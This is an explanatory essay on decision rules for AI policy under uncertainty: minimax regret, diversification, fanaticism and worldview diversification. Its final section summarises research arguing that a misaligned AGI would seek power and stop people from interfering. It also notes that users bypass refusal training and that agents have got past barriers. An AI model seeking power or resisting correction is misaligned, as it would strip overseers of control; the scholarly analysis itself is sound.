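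In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Manski (2025) prefers minimax regret because a choice whose largest regret is small is close to the best choice in every world. Minimax regret and maximin coincide only in special cases, mainly when the best possible result is the same in every world.

Hedging lowers the expected yield for someone who is confident that *p* is 10%. At that estimate, the open policy has an expected yield of 90 and the one-third split has 71.3, so they would be giving up 18.7 units for protection they don't consider worth that much. The same split looks like a small sacrifice for the protection it gives to a committee whose members' estimates run from 5% to 60%.

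An even split is a popular default. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum summary of work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, says that equal shares come close to maximising the lowest expected value when ambiguity is high and similar for every option. Doing nothing is then just one of the options, so ambiguity doesn't justify inaction. In the two-world example, the ambiguity differs between the policies, because the open policy may yield anything from 0 to 100 and the restrictive one only 60 or 80. An even split there has a largest regret of 40, no better than the restrictive policy by itself.

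### Testing a plan until it fails

So far, the government has known all four yields and been unsure only which world it is in. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. If they are right, nobody has the numbers that all three rules require.

Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, lets the yields vary too. It is a procedure rather than a formula:

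1. The people involved list the candidate policies, the uncertain assumptions and what would count as success.
2. Analysts run each policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a policy fails, and describe those conditions as simply as they can.
4. They change the policy to cope with those conditions, run it again and show the decision-makers what each version gives up.

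Analysts may define failure as a large regret or as a result below some minimum. Suppose the government in the example wants at least 50 units in either world. The one-third split achieves 53.3 in the uncontrollable world if a full restrictive policy would achieve exactly 80 there. If the full policy could achieve anything from 40 to 100, the split, which puts two-thirds of the budget into restriction, reaches 50 only when the full policy would achieve at least 75. That threshold falls to 60 if one-sixth of the budget goes to the open policy, and to 50 if none does. The one-third split, which minimises regret, therefore misses the government's target if the government has overestimated what restriction achieves by slightly more than 6%. The government might respond by cutting the open share, or by finding out early how well licensing works.

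The method's main attraction is that people who will never agree on *p* can agree on which conditions would make a plan fail. They can then argue about the narrower question of whether those conditions are plausible. The Federation of American Scientists similarly advises officials to ask what they would do if their view of AI turned out to be wrong.

The analysts still choose the range of assumptions and the minimum a policy must meet. If they report that a policy failed in 12% of the runs, readers may take this as a 12% probability of failure, which would be correct only if every run were equally likely. The method also needs a reasonably good model. Water planners can simulate a river in a dry decade, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI system escaping control.

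### Manski's result on diversification

The one-third share is a case of a general result. Manski considers a planner who must assign treatments A and B to a large population of people who look alike to the planner. The average result would be α if everyone received A and β if everyone received B. The planner knows only which pairs of α and β are possible. Let M(A) be the largest advantage of A over B in any possible world where A is better, and M(B) the largest advantage of B where B is better. Minimax regret then gives treatment B the share

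M(B) / (M(A) + M(B)).

In the example, the open policy is A, with a largest advantage of M(A) = 40, and the restrictive policy is B, with M(B) = 80. The restrictive policy gets a share of 80/120, or two-thirds. As long as either policy might be better, M(A) and M(B) are both above zero and the planner uses both policies. The planner has to estimate only these two largest advantages, not any probabilities.

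*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates hedging with an imaginary disease, x-pox, that infects everyone and kills all who go untreated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone survives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the community, exactly half survive. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either choice. But if the disease arrives in two waves, splitting the treatments in the first wave also works as an experiment. The agency learns which treatment works and saves everyone in the second wave.

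His more realistic example concerns a summer programme that prepares pupils for high school. Under the existing curriculum, pupils complete 2.7 of the 4 high-school grades on average. With the new programme, the average could at first be anything from 0 to 4, so minimax regret assigns it (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0) = 32.5% of the pupils. A year later, 90% of those pupils have completed their first grade, so the average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share rises to 40%. It then rises to 50%, 70% and finally 100% as more results come in. Each year's pupils get the best split, by this rule, for what the planner knows at the time, so nobody has to accept a worse split for later pupils to benefit from the experiment.

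Economic harm from AI suits this approach well. Manski mentions workers who lose their jobs when a plant closes, whom a state could give cash, help with job search or retraining. A labour ministry could divide displaced workers among such schemes and shift the shares as it learned how many found work. Manski defends giving similar people different help, which may seem unfair, on the grounds that everyone has the same chance of each treatment and that societies already accept random tax audits, jury service and draft lotteries. Americans also accept laws that differ between states. He admits that democracies usually insist on actually treating people equally, not just giving them equal chances. *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* considers whether a working democracy could adopt such a policy at all.

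Diversification is poorly suited to loss-of-control risk because it requires that a treatment affect only the people who receive it. Manski gives carbon emissions as a case where this fails, because emissions anywhere change the climate everywhere. Similarly, an AI system that escaped human control in a country with an open policy would endanger countries with restrictive ones. Learning from the different policies could also fail if the first conclusive result were the catastrophe. A government can still divide a research budget between the two worlds, since a useful result about controlling AI remains useful even if other researchers study unemployment.

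Maximizing expected value can also lead to a split if each extra unit of benefit matters less as the total grows. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the yield, so that each doubling of the yield counts the same. The best share for the open policy is then 1 − 2.5*p*, which falls to zero when *p* reaches 40%. When *p* is 20%, the government should divide its budget equally, whereas a government that counted every unit the same would spend everything on the open policy. On this logarithmic scale, minimax regret gives the open policy 29% of the budget instead of 33%, and the maximin share doesn't change. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, shows that minimax regret leads to a split in a large class of such problems.

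Keeping regret low does not always lead a planner to split between treatments when the planner must also learn from a limited sample. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) sets out earlier results for planners who want to keep average regret low across the samples they might have drawn. If enough data would reveal the better treatment, such a planner uses only one treatment, while a planner who penalises the square of regret splits between them. If even unlimited data would not reveal the better treatment, keeping average regret low can lead to either using one treatment or splitting.

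### Several instruments with uncertain effects

An older argument for using several measures applies even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) showed that a government unsure how strongly its measures work should generally use all of them, even if it has only one target.

In an invented example, a government wants to delay the automation of certain jobs by ten months so that workers can retrain, and it considers missing the target in either direction equally bad. Each unit of a hiring subsidy adds one month on average, but the true effect per unit has a standard deviation of one month. With *x* units, the expected squared miss is

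(10 − x)² + x².

The first term is the average shortfall, and the second is the error from not knowing the subsidy's strength, which grows as the government uses more of it. The best choice is 5 units, half of what the government would use if it knew the effect exactly, and the expected squared miss is 50. If the government can also use a tax on automation with the same average effect and the same uncertainty, independent of the subsidy's, the best policy is 3.3 units of each, and the expected squared miss falls to 33.3. Even if the tax's standard deviation were twice the subsidy's, the best policy would include 1.1 units of the tax alongside 4.4 units of the subsidy, with an expected squared miss of 44.4.

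This is diversification in the investor's sense, and it works only if the errors are at least partly independent. Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, analyses a central bank that can change its short-term interest rate or buy assets. Both work through the same channel, but the purchases add uncertainty of their own. In his model, the bank should buy assets only after cutting the rate to zero. Two AI safety programmes that rely on the same test for dangerous behaviour might be related in this way. Supporting both would not hedge against a flaw in the test, because they would fail together.

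Brainard's result also depends on the possibility of overshooting. A government can delay automation for too long or restrict AI too much, but a funder of research against engineered pandemics is very unlikely to reduce that danger too far. If the funder cares only about expected loss and the effects of its grants add up, only each grant's average effect matters, not the uncertainty around it. Such a funder may still spread its money across grants because of diminishing returns.

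Uncertainty does not always call for milder action, either. Economists take from Brainard the principle that policymakers should respond less strongly when they are unsure how powerful a policy is. In Williams's model, the central bank responds to a fall in demand half as strongly as it would under certainty if the standard deviation of the policy's effect equals its average, and 80% as strongly if the standard deviation is half the average. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, contrasts this with ambiguity aversion, under which policymakers who want to limit the damage from ambiguity should often act more strongly than they would under certainty. Jefferson, speaking as vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, gave examples of both approaches. In the 1990s, Alan Greenspan repeatedly persuaded colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising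 interest rates, and inflation fell. In the autumn of 2008, the Federal Reserve quickly cut its rate to almost zero. Jefferson concludes that the right response depends on the circumstances.

### Policies that do not divide

The two-world example assumed a divisible budget, but many AI policies are closer to all-or-nothing. A government either allows a company to publish a powerful model or forbids it, and after publication no one can recall the copies. If the government must choose one policy, the restrictive one is the choice under both minimax regret, where its largest regret is 40 against 80 for the open policy, and maximin. The government could instead draw lots and give the open policy a one-in-three chance, which would bring its *expected* regret down to 26.7 in either world. But this hedges only until the draw, which leaves the government with a single policy and, if that policy is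 wrong, a regret of 40 for the restrictive one or 80 for the open one.

Half measures can also be useless. Suppose that restriction has no effect in the uncontrollable world unless it receives at least 90% of the budget, because an inspection system with gaps stops nobody. The one-third split would then yield 0 in that world instead of 53.3, and its largest regret would be 80. A planner who knew this would put 10% into the open policy, which would lower the largest regret to 36. This is a strong objection to splitting the budget out of habit, but minimax regret still gives a sensible answer once the planner enters the right yields.

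Narayanan and Kapoor think that compromise between views of AI is unlikely to work for policies of this kind, because measures that would contain a superintelligence may worsen the dangers of AI if it is a normal technology. They make an exception for research funding, where they consider compromise healthy. That seems right, because studies of how criminals use AI and studies of how to control AI agents can proceed at the same time. A government that has to choose one rule on publishing models can still hedge by funding research and defences that would help if that rule proves to be a mistake.

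### Changing menus and changing plans

Minimax regret has a peculiarity that expected value and maximin lack. Suppose again that the government must choose one policy outright, and that someone proposes a third policy of subsidising a race to build the most powerful AI. It would yield 150 in the normal world and −20 in the uncontrollable one.

| Policy | Regret if normal | Regret if uncontrollable | Largest regret |
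|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Restrictive | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Subsidised race | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The restrictive policy had the smaller maximum regret before the proposal, but the open policy does now, even though neither policy has changed and the government rejects the race. A lobbyist who understood this could change the decision by proposing something extravagant.

Defenders of minimax regret can reply that the new option was relevant. It showed that far more was possible in the normal world, so restriction would waste more there than the government had thought. This reply is fair if the race was a real possibility, but not if nobody would ever have carried it out. A government that uses the rule should therefore settle which options are feasible before comparing them.

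The government must also decide which worlds to include. Suppose the budget is divisible again and the government adds a world in which the licensed laboratories use their position to seize power. The open policy yields 100 there and the restrictive one −500. Minimax regret now gives the open policy 88% of the budget instead of 33%, however unlikely the new world is. A planner who refuses to state probabilities still has to judge which worlds are too improbable to include, and that judgement can matter more than any later calculation.

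Ambiguity aversion can also make people abandon their own plans. Suppose that exactly one of the mirage, normal technology and autonomous power views is right. Everyone agrees that the mirage view has a one-in-three chance, but nobody knows how to divide the remaining two-thirds between the other two. A funder can either police AI fraud or test models for dangerous abilities. Policing fraud does 100 units of good if the mirage or the normal technology view is right. Testing does 100 if the normal technology or the autonomous power view is right. The funder wants the highest guaranteed expected value. Testing has an expected value of 67 however the two-thirds is divided, but the expected value of policing fraud could be as low as 33, so the funder plans to pay for testing.

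Before the funder spends the money, a study proves the normal technology view wrong. The chance of the mirage view is now between one-third and one, and the chance of autonomous power is between zero and two-thirds. Policing fraud guarantees an expected value of at least 33 and testing guarantees nothing, so the funder switches to policing fraud. Yet it knew from the start that the study might turn out this way, and the opposite result would have made the two programmes equally good. Judged by its original plan, the funder would have been better off not seeing the study. A funder who assigns a definite probability to each view and updates in the usual way never has this problem.

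One remedy is to commit to the original plan, though a government cannot easily bind its successors. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described sets of probabilities that rule out such reversals. In this example, the funder would have to treat even a mirage probability of 100% as possible from the beginning, which discards the only point everyone agreed on. Under Manski's adaptive rule, the planner chooses the best split for each new group based on what the planner knows by then, without committing to a long-term plan. That is probably acceptable for retraining schemes, where each year's workers are a separate group, but harder to accept for a ten-year research programme, which may produce nothing if its funder changes course halfway.

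## When a small chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else

A funder who gives every view a definite probability and maximises expected value avoids such reversals, but a single improbable scenario can then take the whole budget. If a billion people were alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lived for a hundred years, the future would contain 10^16 lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all counts for

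10^16 / 10^9 = 10^7,

or ten million lives. By expected value, removing that chance is ten times better than saving a million people for certain, although it will almost certainly turn out to have made no difference.

Suppose one programme helps workers who lose their jobs to AI and does as much good as saving 1,000 lives. Another programme costs the same and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive today would value the second programme at 8 lives and choose the first. But if all 10^16 future lives count, the second programme is worth ten million lives, 10,000 times as much as the first.

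### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines **fanaticism** as the view that, for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite amount of value *v*, there is some finite amount *V* so large that an ε chance of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this, because any *V* above *v*/ε is large enough.

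The best-known illustration is **Pascal's mugging**, which the philosopher Petra Kosonen retells in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. You are almost sure this is a lie. But if you give it a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is worth more than a wallet. If you think even that chance is too high, the stranger can raise the offer.

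Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, thinks that people who want to protect the distant future are in a different position from the victim in Pascal's mugging, and that there are good arguments that paying the mugger doesn't have a higher expected value than refusing. One possible reason is that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability that the mugger will deliver may shrink as fast as the offer grows. This reasoning is harder to apply to extinction, because a safety programme is no less likely to work if the future is long.

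### The costs of accepting or rejecting fanaticism

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks like a good deal. You make 50,000 swaps and die that night, because your chance of getting any more life has fallen below one in 10^21.

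Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless if they accept every swap, and timid if they refuse one of the swaps however large the prize. Being reckless in this sense is nearly the same as being fanatical. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options hard to accept.

The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose 10^10 happy years come very close to the limit. Then a coin toss that gives you 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails would be better than one that gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails, because the extra second would matter more than all the extra years. If the limit applies to the whole world, the importance of helping poor people today could depend on how well life once went in distant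 galaxies. But a limit would settle the choice between the two programmes. If no loss could count for more than 20 billion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss would count for at most 20 lives, and helping workers would come first.

Another of Wilkinson's arguments against rejecting fanaticism uses stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose you reject fanaticism and turn down a long shot, however large its prize, for a modest sure gain. Now add to both options the value of everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which you cannot change and know little about. If your uncertainty about that value is wide enough, the sure gain hardly improves the chance that the total reaches any given level, because it helps only when the total would otherwise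 have fallen just short. The long shot can improve that chance more at every level, so stochastic dominance requires you to prefer it. Yet you know that you would stop preferring it if you learned exactly what had happened there, whatever that was.

Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. He concedes that, in a similar case involving ancient Egypt, people may know enough about the past to rule out the uncertainty the argument needs. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism.

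Accepting fanaticism also leads to problems. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite and the gamble is better than any prize it can give. Whatever you won, you would want to swap it for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either has this problem or breaks an even more basic principle.

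Fanaticism may not even favour work against extinction. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* objects that in practice fanaticism would have us chase tiny probabilities of infinite value. In an example of Wilkinson's, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day sustain infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic would fund the positronium research, and would also choose it over research on controlling AI unless the AI research raised the chance of infinite value more. Beckstead and Thomas think preventing extinction could have something like this effect, since a flourishing future civilisation would be well placed to achieve infinite value if anyone can. The fanatic would then put preventing extinction first, but mainly for a payoff that is probably impossible.

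### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Part of Monton's argument, as Wilkinson explains it, is that maximising expected value works well on average over a great many gambles, but nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-billion gambles to pay off. Wilkinson replies that this is less convincing in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and some of their unlikely gambles will succeed.

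A rule that ignores every outcome with a probability below one in a million seems to give the programme against extinction no weight, so it favours helping workers. But the result depends on how people describe the outcomes. Loss of control could be described as a single outcome with a probability of 1%, or as 100,000 detailed scenarios with a probability of one in ten million each. The rule would count the single outcome but ignore all 100,000 scenarios, although they add up to the same risk.

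Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The revised rule ignores extinction only if the chance of an outcome at least that bad is below the threshold. But creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold still counts as no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. A minister who used this rule could change the whole budget because of a tiny revision to a forecast.

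The threshold could also apply to different probabilities. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1%. If the threshold applies to that chance, which is far above one in a million, a programme that lowers it by one in a billion still counts almost in full. If the threshold applies to the chance that the programme makes the difference, the programme counts for nothing. Kosonen argues that even people who ignore tiny probabilities should be longtermists.

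### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps every probability above zero but lets people give more weight to worse outcomes. The calculation starts with the value of the worst possible outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adds the weighted value of each step up to a better one. Ordinary expected utility weights each step by the probability *p* of doing at least that well, while Buchak's theory weights it by a function *r*(*p*). A cautious person might use *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%.

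Suppose extinction is worth nothing and survival, with probability *s*, is worth *V*. The risk-weighted value is *s*²*V*, so raising the chance of survival by a tiny amount *d* adds about

2s × d × V,

compared with *d* × *V* under ordinary expected utility. If survival is 99% likely, a cautious person values the programme against extinction about twice as highly as before, because it works like insurance. If survival is only 1% likely, the same person values it at a fiftieth, because it is more like a lottery ticket.

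This doesn't change the ranking of the two programmes. For someone who counts only present people, doubling the value of the programme against extinction raises it from 8 lives to 16, far below 1,000. For someone who counts all future lives, a fiftieth of ten million is 200,000, still far above 1,000. Buchak's theory also does not rule out fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-billion chance of some new benefit has a weight of only 10^(−18), but a large enough benefit makes up for the small weight unless utility has an upper limit.

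Other kinds of caution favour helping displaced workers. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst outcomes from wanting to avoid achieving nothing and from being wary of unknown probabilities. Someone who would hate their money to make no difference has a reason to help displaced workers, and so does someone who distrusts estimates of extinction risk. People who call themselves cautious may therefore disagree about which programme is the safe choice.

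### Whether loss of control is a tiny-probability case

Many people who work on loss of control reject the comparison with Pascal's mugging because they do not think the probability is tiny. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050.

The chance that any one grant prevents a catastrophe is much smaller. Suppose that $100 billion would halve a 1% risk of extinction and that every dollar is equally effective. A grant of $1 million would then lower the risk by one in 20 million. That would save 400 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, so the argument for the grant doesn't depend on there being a vast number of future people.

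*Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses a similar argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that wearing a seatbelt is not fanatical, even though it is very unlikely to save your life on any one journey. The post replies that people may wear seatbelts as a general commitment, which reduces their roughly 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. If so, it does not follow that a one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit justifies any sacrifice. A grant resembles wearing a seatbelt if it is part of a joint effort that could noticeably lower the risk, but not if the whole effort would achieve almost nothing.

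A sceptic can object that the 1% or 2% treats a possibility as a probability. On this view, forecasters give loss of control a small round number because nobody can rule it out, and the stakes are so large that even this number outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecaster, who never goes below 1%, makes the same mistake. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* defends ignoring very low probabilities on similar grounds, based on what we can know rather than how much small chances matter.

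This objection is fair when the only support for an estimate is that the event is conceivable. Loss of control has somewhat more support than the mugger's magic, because AI agents have already got past barriers while pursuing ordinary tasks, as in the Medicare intrusion. That evidence does not show whether the chance of extinction is 1% or one in 100,000, but a sceptic who claims it is one in a billion needs evidence too.

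The AI safety researcher David Krueger (2026) thinks the probability of catastrophe is far from tiny. In a January essay, he expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless people change course, and thinks humanity could be more likely than not to go extinct or be completely disempowered. He concludes that preventing extinction should be "an overriding priority", because extinction would make all other efforts at resilience meaningless. His main remedy is an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

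Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restricting AI, would dispute both the probability and the remedy. Krueger's conclusion also doesn't follow from his probability alone. Even if extinction has a 60% chance, helping displaced workers keeps at least 40% of the value it would have if survival were certain, and more if they benefit before extinction. Work to prevent extinction may still do far more good per dollar, but that depends on how much of the risk it can remove. Krueger thinks measures short of a ban would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also expects that people could lose control gradually as AI displaces them, so some economic measures might be part of his overriding priority.

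### Rules that stop one worldview from taking everything

A worldview is a set of values and factual beliefs that leads its holder to rank priorities in a certain order. Suppose a foundation can buy 100 units of work, each for either the programme for workers or the programme against extinction. It gives 60% credence to a worldview that counts only present people and 40% to one that counts future generations fully.

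MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give a book-length defence of treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. To **maximise expected choiceworthiness**, you multiply how strongly each moral view favours an option by your credence in that view, and add up the results. A unit of work against extinction then scores

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10,000,000 = about 4 million,

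while a unit of help for workers scores 1,000. The foundation should spend everything on extinction, and would do so even if it gave the future-oriented view a credence of just 0.01%.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem is general, with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi first applied to groups of people. Suppose each moral view ranks gambles by expected utility, you do the same, and you agree with your moral views whenever they are unanimous. Your utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

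u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ, with every weight α above zero.

If even one of these views sets no limit on value, the sum has no limit either, so anyone who gives a fanatical view any credence must be fanatical too. One way to avoid this is to follow only the view you find most credible, which here would mean spending everything on workers.

**Worldview diversification** means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then helped to run, does this. One reason is diminishing returns. He guesses that in causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a given sum does *X* units of good under each of nine worldviews and 5*X* under a tenth. Spreading ten such sums evenly yields 9*X* + 5*X* = 14*X*, while putting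 them all behind the best worldview yields only 2 × 5*X* = 10*X*.

With these figures, concentrating the money does better only if the best worldview offers more than nine times as much as each of the others. In the foundation's case, the difference is 10,000-fold, and Karnofsky accepts that diminishing returns probably cannot outweigh differences of several orders of magnitude.

His other main argument does not need a common scale. If people with different values had to agree on rules before knowing which of them would be rich, they might decide that a very rich person should also fund the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. He estimates that the rich person would lose about half the good they could have done by their own standards, while the others would gain far more by theirs. Karnofsky does not say how large each share should be. *Worldview Diversification*, the current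 statement from the same organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, says that the organisation generally sets the shares by how credible it finds each worldview. For the invented foundation, that suggests 60 units for workers and 40 for preventing extinction.

A **moral parliament** gives each moral view delegates in proportion to its credence, here 60 and 40, and lets them debate, bargain and vote. Bostrom (2009), who was working on the idea with Toby Ord, called the metaphor "a bit under-determined". *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) makes it more definite with proportional chances voting, in which an option that gets 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning, so a majority can't ignore the minority.

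If the delegates make no deal, there is a 60% chance that all the money goes to helping workers and a 40% chance that it all goes to preventing extinction. If returns diminish, both sides do better by agreeing to split the budget 60 to 40. On a smooth curve that fits Karnofsky's guess, 60% of the money does 86% as much good for workers as the whole budget would, compared with an expected 60% without a deal. The other 40% does 76% as much good in preventing extinction, compared with an expected 40%.

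Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, study the parliament with the economic theory of bargaining. In one standard solution, the parties maximise the product of their gains, each raised to the power of its bargaining weight. If each side values only its own programme, they maximise

(units for workers)^0.6 × (units for extinction)^0.4,

which again gives 60 and 40. Multiplying the number of future lives by a million would multiply the result for every possible split by the same factor, so the best split would not change. This is how bargaining stops the future-oriented view from taking over.

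| Rule | Units for workers | Units for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 0 | 100 |
| Follow the most credible view | 100 | 0 |
| Diversify in proportion to credence | 60 | 40 |
| Moral parliament without a deal | 60% chance of all 100 | 40% chance of all 100 |
| Moral parliament with bargaining | 60 | 40 |

The choice of rule matters only because the two worldviews lead to different funding decisions. If each unit of safety work lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million instead of one in a billion, it would save an expected 8,000 present lives. Safety work would then rank above helping workers under both worldviews, and all 100 units would go to it under every rule in the table. Evidence about how much a safety programme achieves could therefore be enough to decide the budget, even if the moral question remained open.

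### Arbitrary shares and missed trades

Diversification does not compare stakes across worldviews, so a worldview with enormous stakes does not receive the whole budget. Critics can fairly ask how the shares are set instead. Coefficient Giving admits that it has no precise formula and that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. Equal shares would not solve the problem, because they would depend on how it counted its worldviews (it now lists four). Equal weights on risk models similarly depend on how a planner counts the models.

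Its defence is that a common scale can be just as arbitrary. In an earlier account of its plans, Open Philanthropy gives an example about chickens. Suppose you are unsure whether a chicken matters 1% as much as a human or not at all, and you give each view a 50% chance. If you measure everything in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, and because a dollar can help a huge number of chickens, most of the budget may go to them. If you measure everything in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical and the budget goes to humans. Similarly, someone who thinks that future people matter either as much as present people or hardly at all can favour either group by choosing the unit.

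Fixed shares can also leave every worldview worse off than it needs to be. Suppose the foundation has 100 units to spend in each of two years. This year, a wave of layoffs makes help for workers twice as effective as usual. Next year, a new generation of AI models will make work to prevent extinction twice as effective.

| Plan | Good done for workers | Good done against extinction |
|---|---|---|
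| 60 and 40 units in both years | 120 + 60 = 180 | 40 + 80 = 120 |
| All 100 for workers this year, all 100 against extinction next year | 200 | 200 |

The second plan is better under both worldviews. Open Philanthropy anticipated this problem and considered treating worldviews as agents that can trade, so that each gets more money when money is especially valuable by its standards. It also liked the idea of funding an outstanding opportunity under one worldview when this means giving up only an ordinary amount of good under another. A foundation that does this has to keep track of what each worldview has given up for the others, and its future managers have to make up for it.

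Trading does not remove the conflict with Harsanyi's theorem. A funder that follows its worldviews whenever they all agree, and also ranks gambles by expected utility, is using a weighted sum of their values, even if only implicitly. It can choose weights that make the two worldviews count about equally today. But if it later learns that the future could contain a million times as many lives, it must either give the budget to the future-oriented worldview or change the weights to prevent that.

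## When reducing one risk increases another

Some measures that reduce one AI risk increase another. A law that keeps powerful AI away from criminals also leaves it in fewer hands, and a system that reliably obeys its owner will obey an owner who wants to seize power. Before deciding how much to spend on such a measure, a planner has to work out whether it lowers the total danger. A foundation that funds both retraining workers and safety research can decide on each separately, because neither usually makes the other's problem worse.

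### Alignment and misuse

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users want, and it is one of the main defences against loss of control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that it may also make misuse worse. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that pursues goals and is much better than humans at practically all mental work. Their argument has four steps:

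1. An AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. If it is misaligned, its goals differ from those its designers intended. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so it would have a reason to take them from people and to stop people from interfering.
3. If it is aligned, it does what the people in command of it want. Those people could use it to dominate everyone else.
4. They could carry out such a plan only with a system that follows orders reliably, so successful alignment makes this kind of misuse possible.

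Critics have challenged the second step in two ways. Sharadin argues that extreme power may serve a goal no better than moderate power, and that seizing it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that those downsides would be small for a vastly superior system. Developers also have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, which more power nearly always helps to achieve. Other critics doubt that an AGI would pursue any goal consistently, because training may leave it with separate habits for different situations. The reply is that planning is too useful for an AGI to lack, and that training could also produce power-seeking habits.

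These replies make a takeover credible but don't show how likely it is, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim no more than that. They concede that a system may be less dangerous if it has limited goals or acts from habit.

The objection to the third step is that it depends on whom the system is aligned with. If an AGI served everyone's interests, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, and so reject the philosopher Simon Friederich's stronger claim that aligned AGI is open to misuse by definition. Their practical worry is that designers, people who steal the system and sometimes ordinary users can reapply the same alignment techniques to give it new goals, whomever it originally served.

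Alignment also comes in degrees. It might be good enough to prevent an AI takeover but too imprecise to carry out a dictator's plans, or just good enough for one catastrophic attack while doing little to prevent a takeover. A system whose goals match its owner's today but stay fixed is harder to misuse over a long period, though it may become misaligned as the owner's goals change. A system that keeps following its owner's changing wishes avoids that problem but is more useful to a tyrant.

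The table gives their judgement of five approaches.

| Approach | What it involves | Effect on misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Rewarding answers that people or another AI model prefer | Raises it, by making systems more helpful to whoever gives the instructions |
| Representation engineering | Changing a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest | Raises it, because the same method can make a model dishonest or power-seeking |
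| Corrigibility | Making a system accept corrections to its goals | Could raise it, because someone with bad aims could "correct" the system too |
| Robustness | Keeping behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct increase, and it could block some misuse |
| AI control | Limiting the harm a system can do even if it works against its overseers | A promising way to avoid an increase, but hard to put into practice |

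Learning from feedback also includes training models to refuse harmful requests, which helps prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this protection is weak, since users regularly get around it with cleverly worded requests and a little further training can remove it. Robustness may also have a drawback, because a perfectly robust system will keep any bad goals its developers give it by mistake.

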